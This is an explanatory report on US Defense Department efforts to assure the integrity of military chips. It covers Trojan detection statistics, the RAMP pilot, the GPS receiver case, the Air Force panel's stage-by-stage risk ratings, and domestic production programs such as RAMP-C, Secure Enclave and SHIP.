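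Other checks use the design files. Coleman's tools of quantifiable assurance include ways to prevent or detect Trojans during "place and route", the step in which software decides where each gate goes and how the wires connect them. For example, engineers can fill the empty areas of a layout with working test circuits. An attacker then has little room to add anything, and removing something may make a test fail. Engineers can also compare the final mask data with the layout they approved.

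For third-party IP, engineers look for functions that the supplier's documentation does not mention and confirm that the block in the final layout is the version they reviewed. They can also compare the list of licensed blocks with the chip's floorplan, which shows where each block sits, and look into any block that is not on the list. But NDIA points out that the buyer of a licensed block may not have access to its internal design. If so, a Trojan inside the block could pass all of these comparisons.

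The company under suspicion often produces this evidence itself, and someone who can alter a lot may also be able to alter its log. Such records would not meet Wilt and colleagues' standard for establishing that a chip is sound. They still have some value, because a forger would have to keep the timing data, wafer counts, machine settings and test results consistent with one another. A program can also build its own source of evidence into the chip. The Air Force panel suggested "canary" structures, small features that a buyer can measure to check parts of the manufacturing process without relying on the foundry's records.

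Much of this data also comes from wafer fabrication, which is relatively safe. The panel rated the risk to integrity as high in design, packaging, testing of finished chips, and the loading of settings and software, but not in wafer fabrication. A program that collected excellent fab data and little else would be checking one of the places where tampering is least likely.

### What an alarm means

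A fab's records will contain many oddities that have nothing to do with sabotage. Suppose a lot goes through 1,000 steps, and ordinary problems give each step a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unusual delay. About 63 percent of lots would then have at least one unusual delay. An evaluator who treated every such delay as evidence of an attack would reject most of the fab's output.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged chip has actually been altered. Suppose one chip in 10,000 is altered, and a check detects 90 percent of altered chips but wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. Out of a million chips, 100 are altered, and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean chips. Of the 10,089 flagged chips, only 90, or about 0.9 percent, are altered.

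The check is still useful, because an alarm multiplies the probability of tampering by about 90, and a pass lowers it from one in 10,000 to about one in 99,000. If a second, independent check of the same quality also flags the chip, the probability rises to about 45 percent. But if the same harmless variation in manufacturing sets off both checks, the second alarm adds very little evidence. An evaluator should therefore follow up an unusual power measurement with a different kind of evidence, such as images of the circuit, instead of measuring the power again.

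The result depends heavily on the starting probability, which statisticians call the prior:

| Share of chips altered (the prior) | Chance that an alarm means tampering |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% |

Nobody knows which row applies to the radar chip. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but no comparable record of sabotaged chips exists, and successful sabotage might never be discovered. The probability also depends on the adversary's decisions, which could change after a diplomatic crisis or when a particular weapon becomes more important. The share of a batch that an attacker alters, *f* in the sampling formula, is just as uncertain, because an attacker who knows that the program will inspect 299 chips can alter a smaller share.

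The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure than the detection rate. Testers can run the check on many chips and investigate the ones it flags, although they need a reliable supply of clean chips to do this well. They can measure the detection rate by planting changes, as TRUST did, but the result applies only to the kinds of change the red team thought of. *Uncertainty-Aware Hardware Trojan Detection Using Multimodal Deep Learning* reports that the small number of benchmark Trojans limits both the accuracy of machine-learning detectors and their chance of finding new types. A detector that finds 90 percent of the benchmark Trojans might find far fewer of those designed by a capable intelligence service.

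A program can therefore use these calculations to compare two checks or decide how many chips to sample, but not to find the actual probability that its chip is safe. The Air Force panel went further and concluded in 2023 that assurance cannot be quantified at all. This difficulty also helps explain NSA's levels of assurance, because experts can estimate how much work an attack would take without knowing how often anyone attempts it.

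### The industry objections of 2021

NDIA published its white paper in October 2021, while DoD was still drafting its standards. The paper supports some use of zero trust but warns DoD against relying on it before someone has shown that it works for hardware. The paper is not an official NDIA position. Two of its 11 principal authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which had an obvious interest in keeping the Trusted Foundry program. Others came from universities and from companies that sell design software and security services.

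One objection is that DoD borrowed the idea from computer networks, where it fits better. A network administrator can watch traffic continuously, cut off a suspicious user and send out a software fix within days. After the attack on the software company SolarWinds, for example, Microsoft revoked the certificates involved and quickly updated its security software. A software fix can't remove a Trojan etched into silicon, so a military that finds one after delivery may have to replace the chip in every weapon that uses it.

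This is a good argument against taking the analogy literally, but the difficulty of fixing a chip later is a reason to check it more carefully before use. Some hardware flaws can also be fixed with software. The paper itself describes a storage drive affected by Spectre, a processor vulnerability, and says the drive's maker solved the problem with software updates. DoD also planned to load the most sensitive functions after manufacture, which would limit what a foundry could learn or target.

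Another objection was that the method was immature and that nobody knew its costs or how well it worked. This was true in 2021, and DoD's deputy under secretary for research and engineering said much the same the following April. The congressional committee replied that proving any security model is fundamentally difficult, and that DoD risked creating "an insurmountable hurdle" for the new one. The committee had a point, since nobody had proved that accreditation prevents tampering either. But it was too confident that commercial practice would carry over without unsustainable costs. Phone makers study yield data mostly to find accidental defects, and a saboteur will try to make an attack look like an accidental defect.

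Another objection is that monitoring a supply chain does not guarantee supply. The authors pointed to Taiwan, where a drought in 2021 had reduced some reservoirs to less than 20 percent of capacity and the authorities had asked chipmakers to cut back. A program with perfect records from a Taiwanese fab would still have had to wait for its chips. DoD answered that the method would give it access to technology that accredited suppliers did not offer. That access helps with availability if a program can choose among several foundries, but not if only one makes the chip it needs.

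The paper proposed that DoD keep accreditation and add the new checks to it. Accredited suppliers would receive a lower risk score, and programs would examine other suppliers more closely. DoD accepted much of this in its February 2022 reply to the Inspector General. The Air Force panel later called the choice between accreditation and the new checks "a false dichotomy". It favored using each method where it worked best, because it thought that requiring highly automated leading-edge fabs to adopt controls based on cleared staff would be costly and add little.

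The objection about incentives is that many assurance methods leave the work to designers and customers instead of foundries, and that companies avoid reporting weaknesses because their lawyers fear the consequences. This is harder to answer, since quantifiable assurance needs foundries and IP suppliers to hand over data that they normally keep secret. Coleman suggests that foundries could sell the extra checks as an optional service, which would give them some reason to cooperate. But DoD buys less than 1 percent of the world's chips, and a foundry that does not want to share its process data can turn down the order.

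## What the trials and the 2023 expert review found

DoD tried its evidence-based approach on real designs twice before an expert panel judged it in 2023. First, a program developing a chip for military GPS receivers made its own case for using a commercial foundry. Then a team led by Microsoft applied a draft of DoD's new standard to three chips. Both trials suggested that companies already produce most of the data DoD wants, but that licenses and nondisclosure agreements can stop them from sharing it.

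### The military GPS receiver chip

GPS signals are easy to jam, and an adversary can imitate them to mislead a receiver about its position. The military's M-code signal is stronger and encrypted, which helps against both. DoD wanted a small, low-power M-code receiver card and planned to award up to three contracts to develop it. According to Coleman, the card's custom chip also had to suit every other platform in which the contractors might use it.

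These demands required a manufacturing process that no accredited fab offered, and no foundry that had one was set up to handle designs covered by US arms regulations. The program and its vendors looked for alternatives, such as a different architecture or looser requirements, but found nothing workable. The program manager would not ask for bids until there was a clear way to make the chip.

The designers proposed having the foundry make the chip with its defense-specific elements blank, then loading those functions after manufacture, much as a contractor configures an FPGA. The files sent to the foundry would not reveal what made the chip military.

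The program worked with two DoD offices on the 2019 clarification of the export rules for unprogrammed chips. The vendors then obtained State Department rulings that their own chips were exempt as manufactured.

The technique also moved some of the risk to the loading step, which the Air Force panel later rated a high risk to integrity. Even if the chip is blank, someone at the foundry could still add a circuit that shuts it down.

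### How the program won approval

After the Pentagon's acquisition office refused to relax the accreditation rule, the program took its analysis of other protections to JFAC, DARPA, Sandia and the Secretary of Defense's staff. The acquisition office eventually gave its approval, which let the program fund work up to the chip's preliminary design review. Once the export question was also settled, the program asked for bids on the receiver contracts in December 2019.

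More than 80 percent of the program's solution overlapped with DoD's later draft guidance for custom chips at LoA1. Because the new method grew directly out of the GPS work, a large overlap is expected and is not independent support for the guidance.

Opening this route took more than two years, but waiting for an accredited source might have taken longer. Coleman notes that GlobalFoundries' 14 nm process became available for arms-controlled designs in 2020 and gained accreditation in March 2023. If that process had met the program's needs, waiting for its accreditation would have taken more than three years from the request for bids.

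The panel concluded that the GPS case showed commercial foundries can meet DoD's requirements. This was premature, because the chip was still in design and verification in August 2023. The program had shown only that DoD could approve the use of a commercial foundry, which is a useful precedent.

### The missing third-party IP

The program required its vendors to deliver all their design information and share it with JFAC. Reviewers could then, in principle, rebuild the design from its source files and check the vendor's version against their own.

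Providing the design code and verification records took the vendors relatively little extra work. But the design databases lacked critical blocks of third-party IP, which nondisclosure agreements and limited data rights prevented the vendors from sharing. These gaps limited the reviewers' ability to rebuild the design and verify it independently. They could still examine the vendor's own circuits, but they could not have found a Trojan inside a missing block.

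The program would need an agreement with each IP supplier, preferably before the vendor builds that supplier's block into the chip. A stricter contract with the vendor would not have solved the problem, since a vendor cannot hand over files it has no right to share. Changes among the contractors and suppliers complicated the rights further. Coleman also recommends that contracts define an acceptable data delivery, which would at least reveal a missing block when the files arrive.

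### The RAMP pilot

Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP) was the only DoD program developing quantifiable assurance in 2023. DoD made the first award in September 2020 and the second in August 2021, according to Microsoft, which led the project. Engineers used a government version of Microsoft's cloud service to design the chips and send the finished layouts to the foundries.

BAE Systems designed two of the chips, a microprocessor for space and a chip that mixed analog and digital circuits. Raytheon designed the third, a digital transceiver built as a chiplet, a small die meant to share a package with others. Two designs went to Intel's 16 process and one to GlobalFoundries' 12LP. Design work began in November 2021, the layouts went to the fabs in December 2022, and the wafers were finished by May 2023. DoD planned to end this phase of the program that August.

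The pilot tested the draft standard as much as the chips. DoD wanted to find the standard's faults before making it final, so it asked the companies for corrections. The pilot covered only LoA1 and only the steps from design to shipping finished wafers.

### What the companies delivered and the reviewers caught

Both design teams and both foundries delivered the data that DoD requested. Reviewers confirmed that the companies already recorded every item except country of origin in the normal course of their work. This is the pilot's most encouraging result, because DoD would mostly be asking for records that already exist. The exception is awkward because Section 224 requires DoD's standards to address manufacturing location, which *Microelectronics Policy, Standards and Guidance* (Rink, 2023) lists first among the law's topics.

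Some of the work was new to the companies. Design teams do not usually examine licensed IP for signs of tampering, and the foundries had to do extra work to collect and report their data. Coleman attributes most of the extra work to this being a first attempt. The review at the preliminary design stage took the longest, and later deliveries went faster once the companies had procedures in place.

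The reviewers found inconsistencies, gaps and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data. A Raytheon vice president told Microsoft that the process had "uncovered several opportunities to assure the security of our design." Neither account describes specific findings. A vulnerability could be a test port left open by mistake or a circuit added by a spy, so the result shows that a second review finds problems, but not that it would find sabotage.

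Battelle acted as a red team from inside the program and MITRE from outside it. Coleman does not report that either of them planted a change for the reviewers to find, a test DARPA had arranged in its TRUST program. The pilot therefore gives no detection rate, even for simple attacks.

It did not establish that the three chips were safe to use either. DoD expected them to meet the LoA1 minimum, but JFAC still had to analyze the remaining risk. The draft standard treated all threats as equally likely and equally harmful, and DoD had no guidance on how much risk was tolerable. The pilot's managers wanted companies to see the data as evidence for the program office to weigh, not as something that passes or fails. That is reasonable, but the program office still has to decide whether to put the chip in a weapon.

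Timing was another weakness. If a reviewer raises a concern about a design file weeks after the engineers have moved on, the engineers may have to redo all the work that depends on that file. DoD had to change its original delivery schedule because the schedule did not match the order in which designers normally work.

### The data-sharing barrier

Third-party IP caused less trouble in RAMP than in the GPS program, but licensing restrictions still meant deliveries were made "on a per-name basis", presumably meaning that only individually named reviewers could see the files. Some makers of design software also required a nondisclosure agreement before anyone could look at their tools' output. That output includes the reports showing whether a layout matches its netlist, so a reviewer can do little without it.

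If a chip contains IP from eight suppliers, its designers use tools from four vendors, and each company has to approve each of ten reviewers, the review needs 120 permissions. Lawyers can manage that for three pilot designs, but it would be a heavy burden across all of DoD's weapons programs. Coleman calls sharing proprietary data a major barrier and doubts that the pilot's arrangements would work on a larger scale.

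The reviewers also struggled with the data they did receive. There was a daunting amount of it, and companies had compiled it by hand in different formats. Reviewers mostly examined one kind of record at a time, although the most useful clues may come from comparing several kinds. DoD planned to give reviewers written instructions and hoped machine learning could take over some of the searching.

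Licensed IP was still a problem in 2026. GOMACTech, an annual conference on defense microelectronics, held a panel that March on security standards and tools. Its organizers described current ways of deciding how to integrate IP securely as ad hoc, inefficient and incomplete. They said an emerging IEEE standard might help, but warned that adversaries could read it too.

### What the pilot left untested

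RAMP left out FPGAs, off-the-shelf parts, and packaging, which the Air Force panel considered one of the riskiest stages. It also left out LoA2 and LoA3, so the method remains untested for the systems whose failure would do the most damage.

The choice of foundries made the test easier because Intel and GlobalFoundries both wanted defense work. DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process on March 31, 2023, while the pilot's wafers were in production. The two companies' cooperation is weak evidence of how a foundry that does not need DoD's business would respond to the same request.

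DoD also ran the pilot with very few people. RAMP and a separate packaging program together had about four full-time staff on the government side, most of them contractors. The wider assurance effort had 215, but the panel could not work out how many of them were developing the new method.

Reviewers were still assessing the manufacturing data when the panel reported. DoD does not appear to have since published the outcome or JFAC's analysis of the remaining risk. The similarly named RAMP-C program, which Intel completed in July 2026 (Intel, 2026), helped develop domestic production and was not a continuation of this test.

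### The Air Force panel

In July 2022 a congressional committee directed the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, to review the new method. She assembled 27 experts from government, defense contractors, the chip industry and universities. They met four times in person, heard briefings from supporters of both approaches, and published their consensus on August 3, 2023, two months after the committee's deadline.

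Five of the 27 panelists worked for companies that Microsoft lists as taking part in RAMP: Microsoft itself, Intel, Raytheon, Synopsys and Zero ASIC. The panel was willing to criticize the pilot, and complained that the work had no clear definition of success. But its other main complaint was that RAMP needed more money and staff, which a participating company would be happy to endorse. The panel also included specialists from NSA, Sandia and the Navy's Crane laboratory, who had less commercial interest in the findings.

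Its best-known finding is that assurance can be evaluated but not measured or quantified, which makes "quantifiable assurance" a misnomer. Coleman gives little direct argument for this, but her account of risk suggests one. The chance of a successful attack depends on the adversary's skill, what the adversary would gain, how many weaknesses the chip has, how long the adversary has to exploit them, and the consequences of being caught. The defender cannot observe most of these, although a laboratory can measure how some individual checks perform.

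The panel proposed a British safety principle called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", in place of a number. Under ALARP, an organization keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The radar chip's program would probably pay for a second engineer to compare the layout with the netlist, but might refuse to destroy 300 finished chips in search of a few swapped dies. The program still needs at least a rough estimate of how much risk each measure removes.

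### Risk by stage

The panel rated each stage of a custom chip's life, assuming the protections available at the time. "Varies" in this table means the result depends mainly on the weapons program's decisions.

| Stage | Chance of tampering | Risk to integrity | Risk to confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Design | High | High | Varies |
| Verification | Medium | Medium-high | Varies |
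| Mask making | Low | Medium-low | Low |
| Wafer fabrication | Low | Medium-low | Low |
| Packaging | High | High | Medium-high |
| Testing of finished chips | High | High | Medium-high |
| Configuration and software loading | High | High | Varies |
| Integration into the weapon | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Operation and maintenance | Varies | Varies | Varies |

Based on these ratings, the panel wanted new spending to go to design, packaging, testing and configuration, and said that more security for advanced mask and wafer fabrication should not be a priority. DoD had spent most of its effort on securing masks and wafers, where the risk was lowest and DoD had the least influence. It can impose conditions on design and configuration much more easily, because defense contractors usually do that work.

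### How well the ranking holds up

The ratings rest on the panel members' judgment. Coleman cites no attack trials or count of past incidents to support them. The panel heard three classified briefings, on threats, CHIPS Act subsidies for domestic chipmaking, and gaps in the assurance of advanced chips. These may have contained better evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

The reasoning behind the ranking is fairly strong where it compares design with manufacturing. A fab measures its output constantly, and someone can compare the masks with the approved layout. A circuit added early in the design is already in the approved files, so later comparisons against them won't reveal it. The panel also thought leading fabs guard their customers' designs so closely that an attacker would find almost any other target easier.

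The ranking is weaker where it compares manufacturing with packaging. The panel gave tampering a high consequence at every stage, so its integrity ratings differ only because of the chance of tampering. They don't reflect how many chips an attack would alter or how easily inspectors would find the change. A change to a mask affects every chip, while a packager might swap only a few. Suppose an attack at the packaging house is ten times as likely as one on the masks, but would alter 17 of the 1,700 radar chips instead of all of them. The mask attack would still produce ten times as many altered chips on average, though inspectors would find it much more easily.

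The ranking also covers only digital custom chips made with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors used in advanced processes, or with newer devices. Many military chips come from older plants with much less automation, and the review doesn't show that tampering is equally difficult there. The ratings assume existing protections, so a low rating is a reason not to add more security at a fab, but it doesn't justify removing any.

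In a better test, red teams with similar budgets would try to tamper with a chip at each stage, without telling the reviewers which chips they had altered. Until someone runs such a test, the ranking is a reasonable guide to where DoD should look first, but weak evidence of how much safer one stage is than another.

### Trusting people and trusting data

Coleman sums up the two approaches by saying that accreditation relies on trust in humans and quantifiable assurance on trust in data. Each can partly cover the other's weakness. If a cleared employee betrayed the program, independent checks of the data could reveal it. Data cannot satisfy a law that restricts who may see a design, so a classified chip needs cleared people however good its records are.

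The two methods differ less sharply in practice. In the RAMP pilot, company staff chose, formatted and compiled much of the data by hand, so the government was trusting those people too. The panel accepted that both methods depend on underlying systems such as security clearances and the handling of materials.

### Overlays and assurance cases

The panel proposed that DoD offer both accreditation and data checks as overlays, sets of extra steps added to a foundry's normal commercial process. One overlay would provide independent checks of integrity, another would meet the export rules, and a third would protect classified information, as accreditation already does.

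To show how the pieces might fit together, the panel sketched three grades each of confidentiality and integrity:

| Grade | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Ordinary commercial vetting and cybersecurity | Ordinary commercial testing |
| Middle | Separate data storage, controlled scrap, and only US persons on export-controlled work | Checks of third-party IP and wafer tests |
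| Top | Design on a classified network, with cleared staff overseeing masks and wafers | Independent review of the design and JFAC's physical examination of finished chips |

A program could choose a different grade from each column. An encryption chip for nuclear forces might need the top grade in both. A chip like the GPS receiver's, which has no military features when it leaves the foundry, might need only modest secrecy during manufacture but strong integrity checks, a combination that accreditation alone does not offer.

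The panel hoped that standard requirements would attract several competing suppliers, including some in Europe, Japan and Taiwan. It also wanted independent assessors to check all three overlays. But the GPS program shows how the top grade of integrity could fail in practice, since independent reviewers can't fully review a design without all of its IP.

The panel also wanted each overlay to come with an assurance case, a document that sets out a claim about the chip and the argument, evidence, and assumptions behind it. For the radar chip, one claim might be that the layout contains only approved functions. The argument would be that engineers reviewed the source code and that each later file matched the one before. The evidence would be the review notes and comparison logs. One assumption might be that a licensed memory controller contains only what its supplier says it contains.

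This format would record the memory controller's weak point where the official who accepts the risk can see it, although it would not make the controller any safer. The official could easily miss the same weak point in a folder of passed tests.

The panel wanted two sets of standards. One would guide companies in making chips and building assurance cases for them. The other would help weapons programs decide whether a chip with a given assurance case was good enough for a particular system. This second set would also cover off-the-shelf parts, whose design a program usually cannot change, though it can choose another product or add protection elsewhere in the weapon.

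### What DoD had carried out by 2026

The panel made 12 recommendations. DoD adopted the general idea of combining accreditation with evidence, but few of the specific arrangements the panel wanted.

| Recommendation | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use evidence alongside accreditation | Adopted in the June 2025 instruction |
| Adopt a new name for the combined approach | The instruction uses "evidence-based assurance", not the panel's name |
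| Offer standard overlays | The instruction does not mention them |
| Write a two-part standard with assurance cases | No sign of publication |
| Publish guidance as it becomes ready | Partly done, with NSA's LoA1 guide for custom chips in August 2026 |
| Appoint an executive agent | The instruction names none |
| Create a standards board led by NSA | The instruction names none |
| Increase funding for the new method | Unclear |

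Congress told DoD to issue a directive on access to trusted chips by September 30, 2019, but the instruction did not take effect until June 27, 2025, almost six years later. In October 2023, DoD expected to finish the instruction in April 2024 and said the Air Force review had informed the draft, according to Reed (2023), in *Program Protection and Secure Cyber Resilient Engineering Initiatives*.

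The Department of Defense describes evidence-based assurance as "justified confidence", which is close to the panel's view that assurance can be evaluated without a number. But the instruction does not specify how much evidence is enough, so the gap that the RAMP pilot exposed remains. A Department of Defense program page still uses the method's old name, "Quantifiable Assurance".

The executive agent would have been a single office that connected weapons programs with suppliers of assured chips. The panel modeled it on DoD's existing agent for anti-tamper technology, whose technical director was a panel member and briefed the others on the idea. The instruction instead divides the work between the research and engineering office, which develops the methods, and DMEA, under the acquisition office, which sets the procedures and criteria for using them. DMEA, which accredits suppliers, thus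 also has a large say in the alternative to accreditation.

The 2024 version of Instruction 5200.44 also lets component heads approve exceptions, a change DoD was already drafting before the panel reported. This would have helped the GPS program. A similar program today could seek approval within its own department instead of from the Pentagon's acquisition office.

According to HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics*, a summary of budget documents, funding for the program that includes the new method fell from about $688 million in fiscal 2024 to a request of $512 million for 2026. But the program also pays for packaging, radiation-hardened chips and access to advanced foundries, so these totals do not show whether the new method got more money.

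Outside groups kept asking for much of what the panel had recommended. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) found that DoD still lacked a comprehensive approach. It recommended that DoD continue developing quantifiable assurance, accept more risk than in the past, and give program managers more authority to weigh that risk. In June 2024, NDIA (2024) called for tiered assurance standards. According to I-Connect007, its plan included a joint industry-government group to develop and certify them. This group would resemble the standards board that DoD had not created.

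In March 2026, nearly nine months after the instruction took effect, DoD was still introducing it to engineers and contractors. A workshop at GOMACTech explained the policy, invited feedback, and had participants practice applying evidence-based assurance to specific cases in a tabletop exercise.

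## How DoD secured domestic leading-edge production and packaging

While DoD was working out how to judge chips from commercial fabs, it also paid companies for advanced chip manufacturing and packaging in the United States. The RAMP-C program prepared defense contractors to use Intel's 18A process, and Secure Enclave pays Intel to make advanced chips for the government in volume. SHIP developed packages that combine several dies.

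| | RAMP-C | Secure Enclave | SHIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | DoD's research and engineering office | DoD, with Commerce Department money | DoD's research and engineering office |
| Money | Not disclosed | About $3.2 billion | About $198 million for the first two phases |
| Dates | 2021 to July 2026 | Awarded September 2024, still running | First awards in 2019 |
| Main companies | Intel, Qualcomm | Intel | Intel, Qorvo |
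| Public output | Tested prototypes, number unknown | None announced | Packages for BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin |

The Trusted and Assured Microelectronics program, in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, sponsored both RAMP-C and SHIP, though people often credit them to DARPA. The Navy's Crane laboratory led the technical work. The National Security Technology Accelerator (NSTXL), which manages a consortium of suppliers for Crane, handled the agreements.

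The mistake probably comes from a DARPA program called CHIPS, which developed common interfaces for connecting dies. It is separate from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes domestic chipmaking. NSWC Crane (2019) described DARPA's program as a precursor to SHIP, and I-Connect007 noted that defense officials often discussed the two programs together.

### RAMP-C and Intel's 18A process

18A stands for 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nm, a nominal size like those of other nodes. In an 18A transistor, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides. Intel also moved the power wires to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room on the front for signal wires. Both changes let a chip do more computing per watt, which matters in a drone or satellite with little power to spare. DoD's most advanced accredited process, at GlobalFoundries, is 12 nm.

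The new layout may make a finished chip harder to check. Laboratories often use infrared light to look through the bare silicon on the back of a working chip, and power wires there obstruct the view.

DoD invited proposals for RAMP-C in January 2021 to gain domestic access to processes finer than 7 nm, partly to run AI software in radar, electronic warfare and autonomous systems. That August, NSTXL's *DoD and S2MARTS Impacting the Microelectronics Ecosystem* (2021) announced awards to Intel and Qualcomm. Qualcomm's award was presumably for design work, since other companies make its chips. Nobody disclosed the value of Intel's contract, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel wins Defense Department contract for cutting-edge chip foundry services* (2021). Intel gives both September and October 2021 as the program's launch date.

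In the first phase, Intel planned the process and worked with software companies on design tools and ready-made circuits. Outside engineers cannot design for a new process without these, and Intel had only just opened a foundry business to make other companies' chips. In the second phase, Boeing and Northrop Grumman joined a group of customers that already included Nvidia, Qualcomm, Microsoft and IBM. The third phase, in which prototypes would be made and tested, began in April 2024. Two smaller defense suppliers, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems, joined in January 2025, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Foundry Wraps Up RAMP-C, Turns to Secure Enclave for Defense Chips*.

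Intel announced on July 28, 2026, that it had completed the program. Customers had developed test chips, which measure how well circuits work on a new process, and defense contractors had then taped out early versions of actual products. Intel said it had supported the tapeout and testing of these prototypes, but did not say how many there were, which contractors designed them or how well they worked. When the third phase began, DoD's head of microelectronics said in a statement released by Intel (2024) that the program was intended to demonstrate prototype production in 2025.

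### What RAMP-C left open

RAMP-C gave defense contractors access to a leading-edge process at about the same time as commercial customers, which Intel described as a first in decades. The program has not publicly shown that the resulting chips are free of tampering.

In 2021, NSTXL said that RAMP, RAMP-C and SHIP would all use quantifiable assurance to improve the integrity and confidentiality of designs. When Intel announced the completion of RAMP-C five years later, it reported no findings from such work. A DoD program manager quoted in the announcement said that companies could now make "trusted microelectronics" in the United States. The announcement does not mention DMEA accreditation, so the phrase may not have its usual DoD meaning. In the separate RAMP pilot, reviewers collected data from Intel, but only on the older Intel 16 process. A program that wants to use 18A may therefore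 have to build its own case for the chip's integrity.

DoD also wanted RAMP-C to bring Intel commercial customers who would pay for most of a leading-edge fab, because DoD's own orders are too small to support one. Intel did not announce its first outside customer for 18A until November 18, 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). The customer, which Intel did not name, had signed up for a variant called 18A-P. Nvidia, Microsoft and the other companies in RAMP-C had evidently been able to try the process for years without committing to production.

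Intel is also using 18A for its own product for defense and space buyers. In July 2026 it introduced Starfire, a satellite processor, and promoted the chip's domestic manufacture as an advantage over rivals, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Intel sends its most advanced 18A node into orbit*. A satellite builder could buy this leading-edge processor without paying to design one, but would have less control over the design than with a custom chip.

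### Secure Enclave

RAMP-C took defense designs as far as prototypes, and Intel now directs the program's customers to Secure Enclave for volume production. On September 16, 2024, Intel announced an award of up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave (Intel, 2024), though later accounts put it at $3.2 billion. Commerce pays from CHIPS Act funds, and DoD manages the work. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) described the aim as an "end-to-end production capability" for the military's advanced chips.

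The funding caused a long dispute. DoD originally planned to provide $2.5 billion of the $3.5 billion, but it withdrew in February 2024, and Congress made Commerce responsible for the whole amount. Fortune (2024) reported that Commerce then canceled a planned research program and had to turn down Applied Materials' request for support for a $4 billion project in Silicon Valley. Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that DoD should pay for any secure program itself, because Congress had meant the CHIPS money to revive domestic production in general.

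André Brunel, a technology lawyer, made the best argument for using CHIPS money in a commentary for Federal Times (2024). He thought the slow and unpredictable defense budget would have delayed the enclave beyond 2027, the year by which a US admiral had predicted China would try to attack Taiwan. This argument's strength depends on how soon the enclave starts producing chips, and Intel had received little of the money by mid-2026.

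### What an enclave inside a commercial fab means

Much of Secure Enclave is secret, so outsiders have to infer how it works. Brunel described it as a classified manufacturing facility, while Albon reported that its funding would go toward improving commercial fabs. Both descriptions would fit a commercial plant with added arrangements for classified work.

The Secure Enclave award is also too small to pay for a complete leading-edge fab that only DoD used, though it could pay for a separate room or a few dedicated machines. Intel (2021) expected to spend about $20 billion on two new fabs in Arizona, or $10 billion each. The award would cover about a third of one such fab, and *Fortune* reported that the program extends over several states.

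An enclave therefore probably resembles the security overlay that IBM provides for trusted production at other companies' plants. For the radar chip, engineers might keep the design files on a classified network and let only cleared staff work with the masks. The wafers could still go through the same machines as Intel's laptop processors, with a custody record for each wafer and controlled destruction of scrap. Intel would run the machines around the clock for its own products, whereas a government fab would have sat idle most of the time.

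This is a partial return to the older approach. The RAMP pilot was meant partly to show that DoD could use commercial technology without a closed, secure facility. Less than two years after the pilot's wafers were finished, the government was paying to add secure production to commercial fabs. The two approaches are compatible, because evidence about a chip does not satisfy the rules for handling classified designs. But an enclave that relies on cleared staff alone has the main weakness of accreditation. Brunel quoted Mark Lewis, a former head of modernization in DoD's research and engineering office, who criticized the Trusted Foundry program by saying that the biggest threats often come from supposedly vetted people "inside the fence line".

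### The government's stake in Intel

On August 22, 2025, Intel agreed to give the Commerce Department shares in exchange for $8.9 billion in federal money that Intel had not yet received. Of that, $5.7 billion was from ordinary CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave. Commerce would get up to 433.3 million shares, about 10 percent of the company, for roughly $20.50 each. Intel still had to carry out the Secure Enclave work.

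The shares for Secure Enclave are in escrow, and Intel releases them as the government pays it for the work, so the releases are a rare public measure of the program's progress. Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its second-quarter financial report, shows that it released 13 million shares in the first half of 2026 and had 143 million left. At $20.50 a share, the government would have paid about $270 million in those six months, or about 8 percent of the award. Intel released 7 million of the shares in the second quarter, and at that pace the rest would take about five more years. This is only a rough guide, because payments could speed up and Intel's accounts treat about half of the remaining shares as no longer contingent on payment.

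The deal also discourages Intel from giving up its fabs, as IBM did. If Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 percent, the government can buy another 241 million Intel shares at $20 each. In June 2026, Intel recorded a liability of $15.6 billion for the 143 million shares in escrow, or about $109 a share. If a share is worth at least that much, selling control of the foundry would cost Intel's other shareholders more than $20 billion.

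This protects DoD against a sale, but not against a decision to stop developing new processes, like the one GlobalFoundries made in 2018. Intel's report lists its efforts to win large outside customers for its next process, 14A, among its uncertainties. As a shareholder, the government could do little about such a decision. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the stake came without a board seat and that Commerce planned to vote with Intel's board on matters requiring shareholder approval.

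Owning Intel shares does not give DoD any right to inspect wafers or manufacturing records. It would need to get those rights through the Secure Enclave contract. Intel warned that political changes in Washington could lead to the share agreement being challenged or voided, according to The Nightly's *Intel says Trump deal has risks for shareholders, international sales*.

### Why a small buyer would want several dies in one package

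State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging (SHIP) addresses the cost of designing an advanced chip, which can come to $300,000 per chip for a program that needs only 1,000.

A package with several dies lets the program buy most of the circuitry ready-made. If the radar needs fast general-purpose logic and a special circuit for radio signals, the program could buy a commercial FPGA die for the logic and design only the special circuit, perhaps for $20 million on an older process. Design would then cost $20,000 per package, or $4,000 if four other programs of the same size used the same special die.

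The dies must exchange data, so DARPA's work on common interfaces mattered. Intel's packages use a published standard called the Advanced Interface Bus. A designer who follows it can, in principle, connect a new die to an existing one without redesigning both.

Small dies also waste less silicon. If defects occur at random, with an average of *D* per square centimeter, the share of dies of area *A* with no defects is e^(−*DA*). With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 45 percent of 8-square-centimeter dies would work. If the designers split the same circuitry into four dies of 2 square centimeters, 82 percent of those would work, and the manufacturer could discard the bad ones before assembly. A buyer of 1,000 chips probably saves more from the lower design cost, but the better yield also lowers the price it pays for commercial dies.

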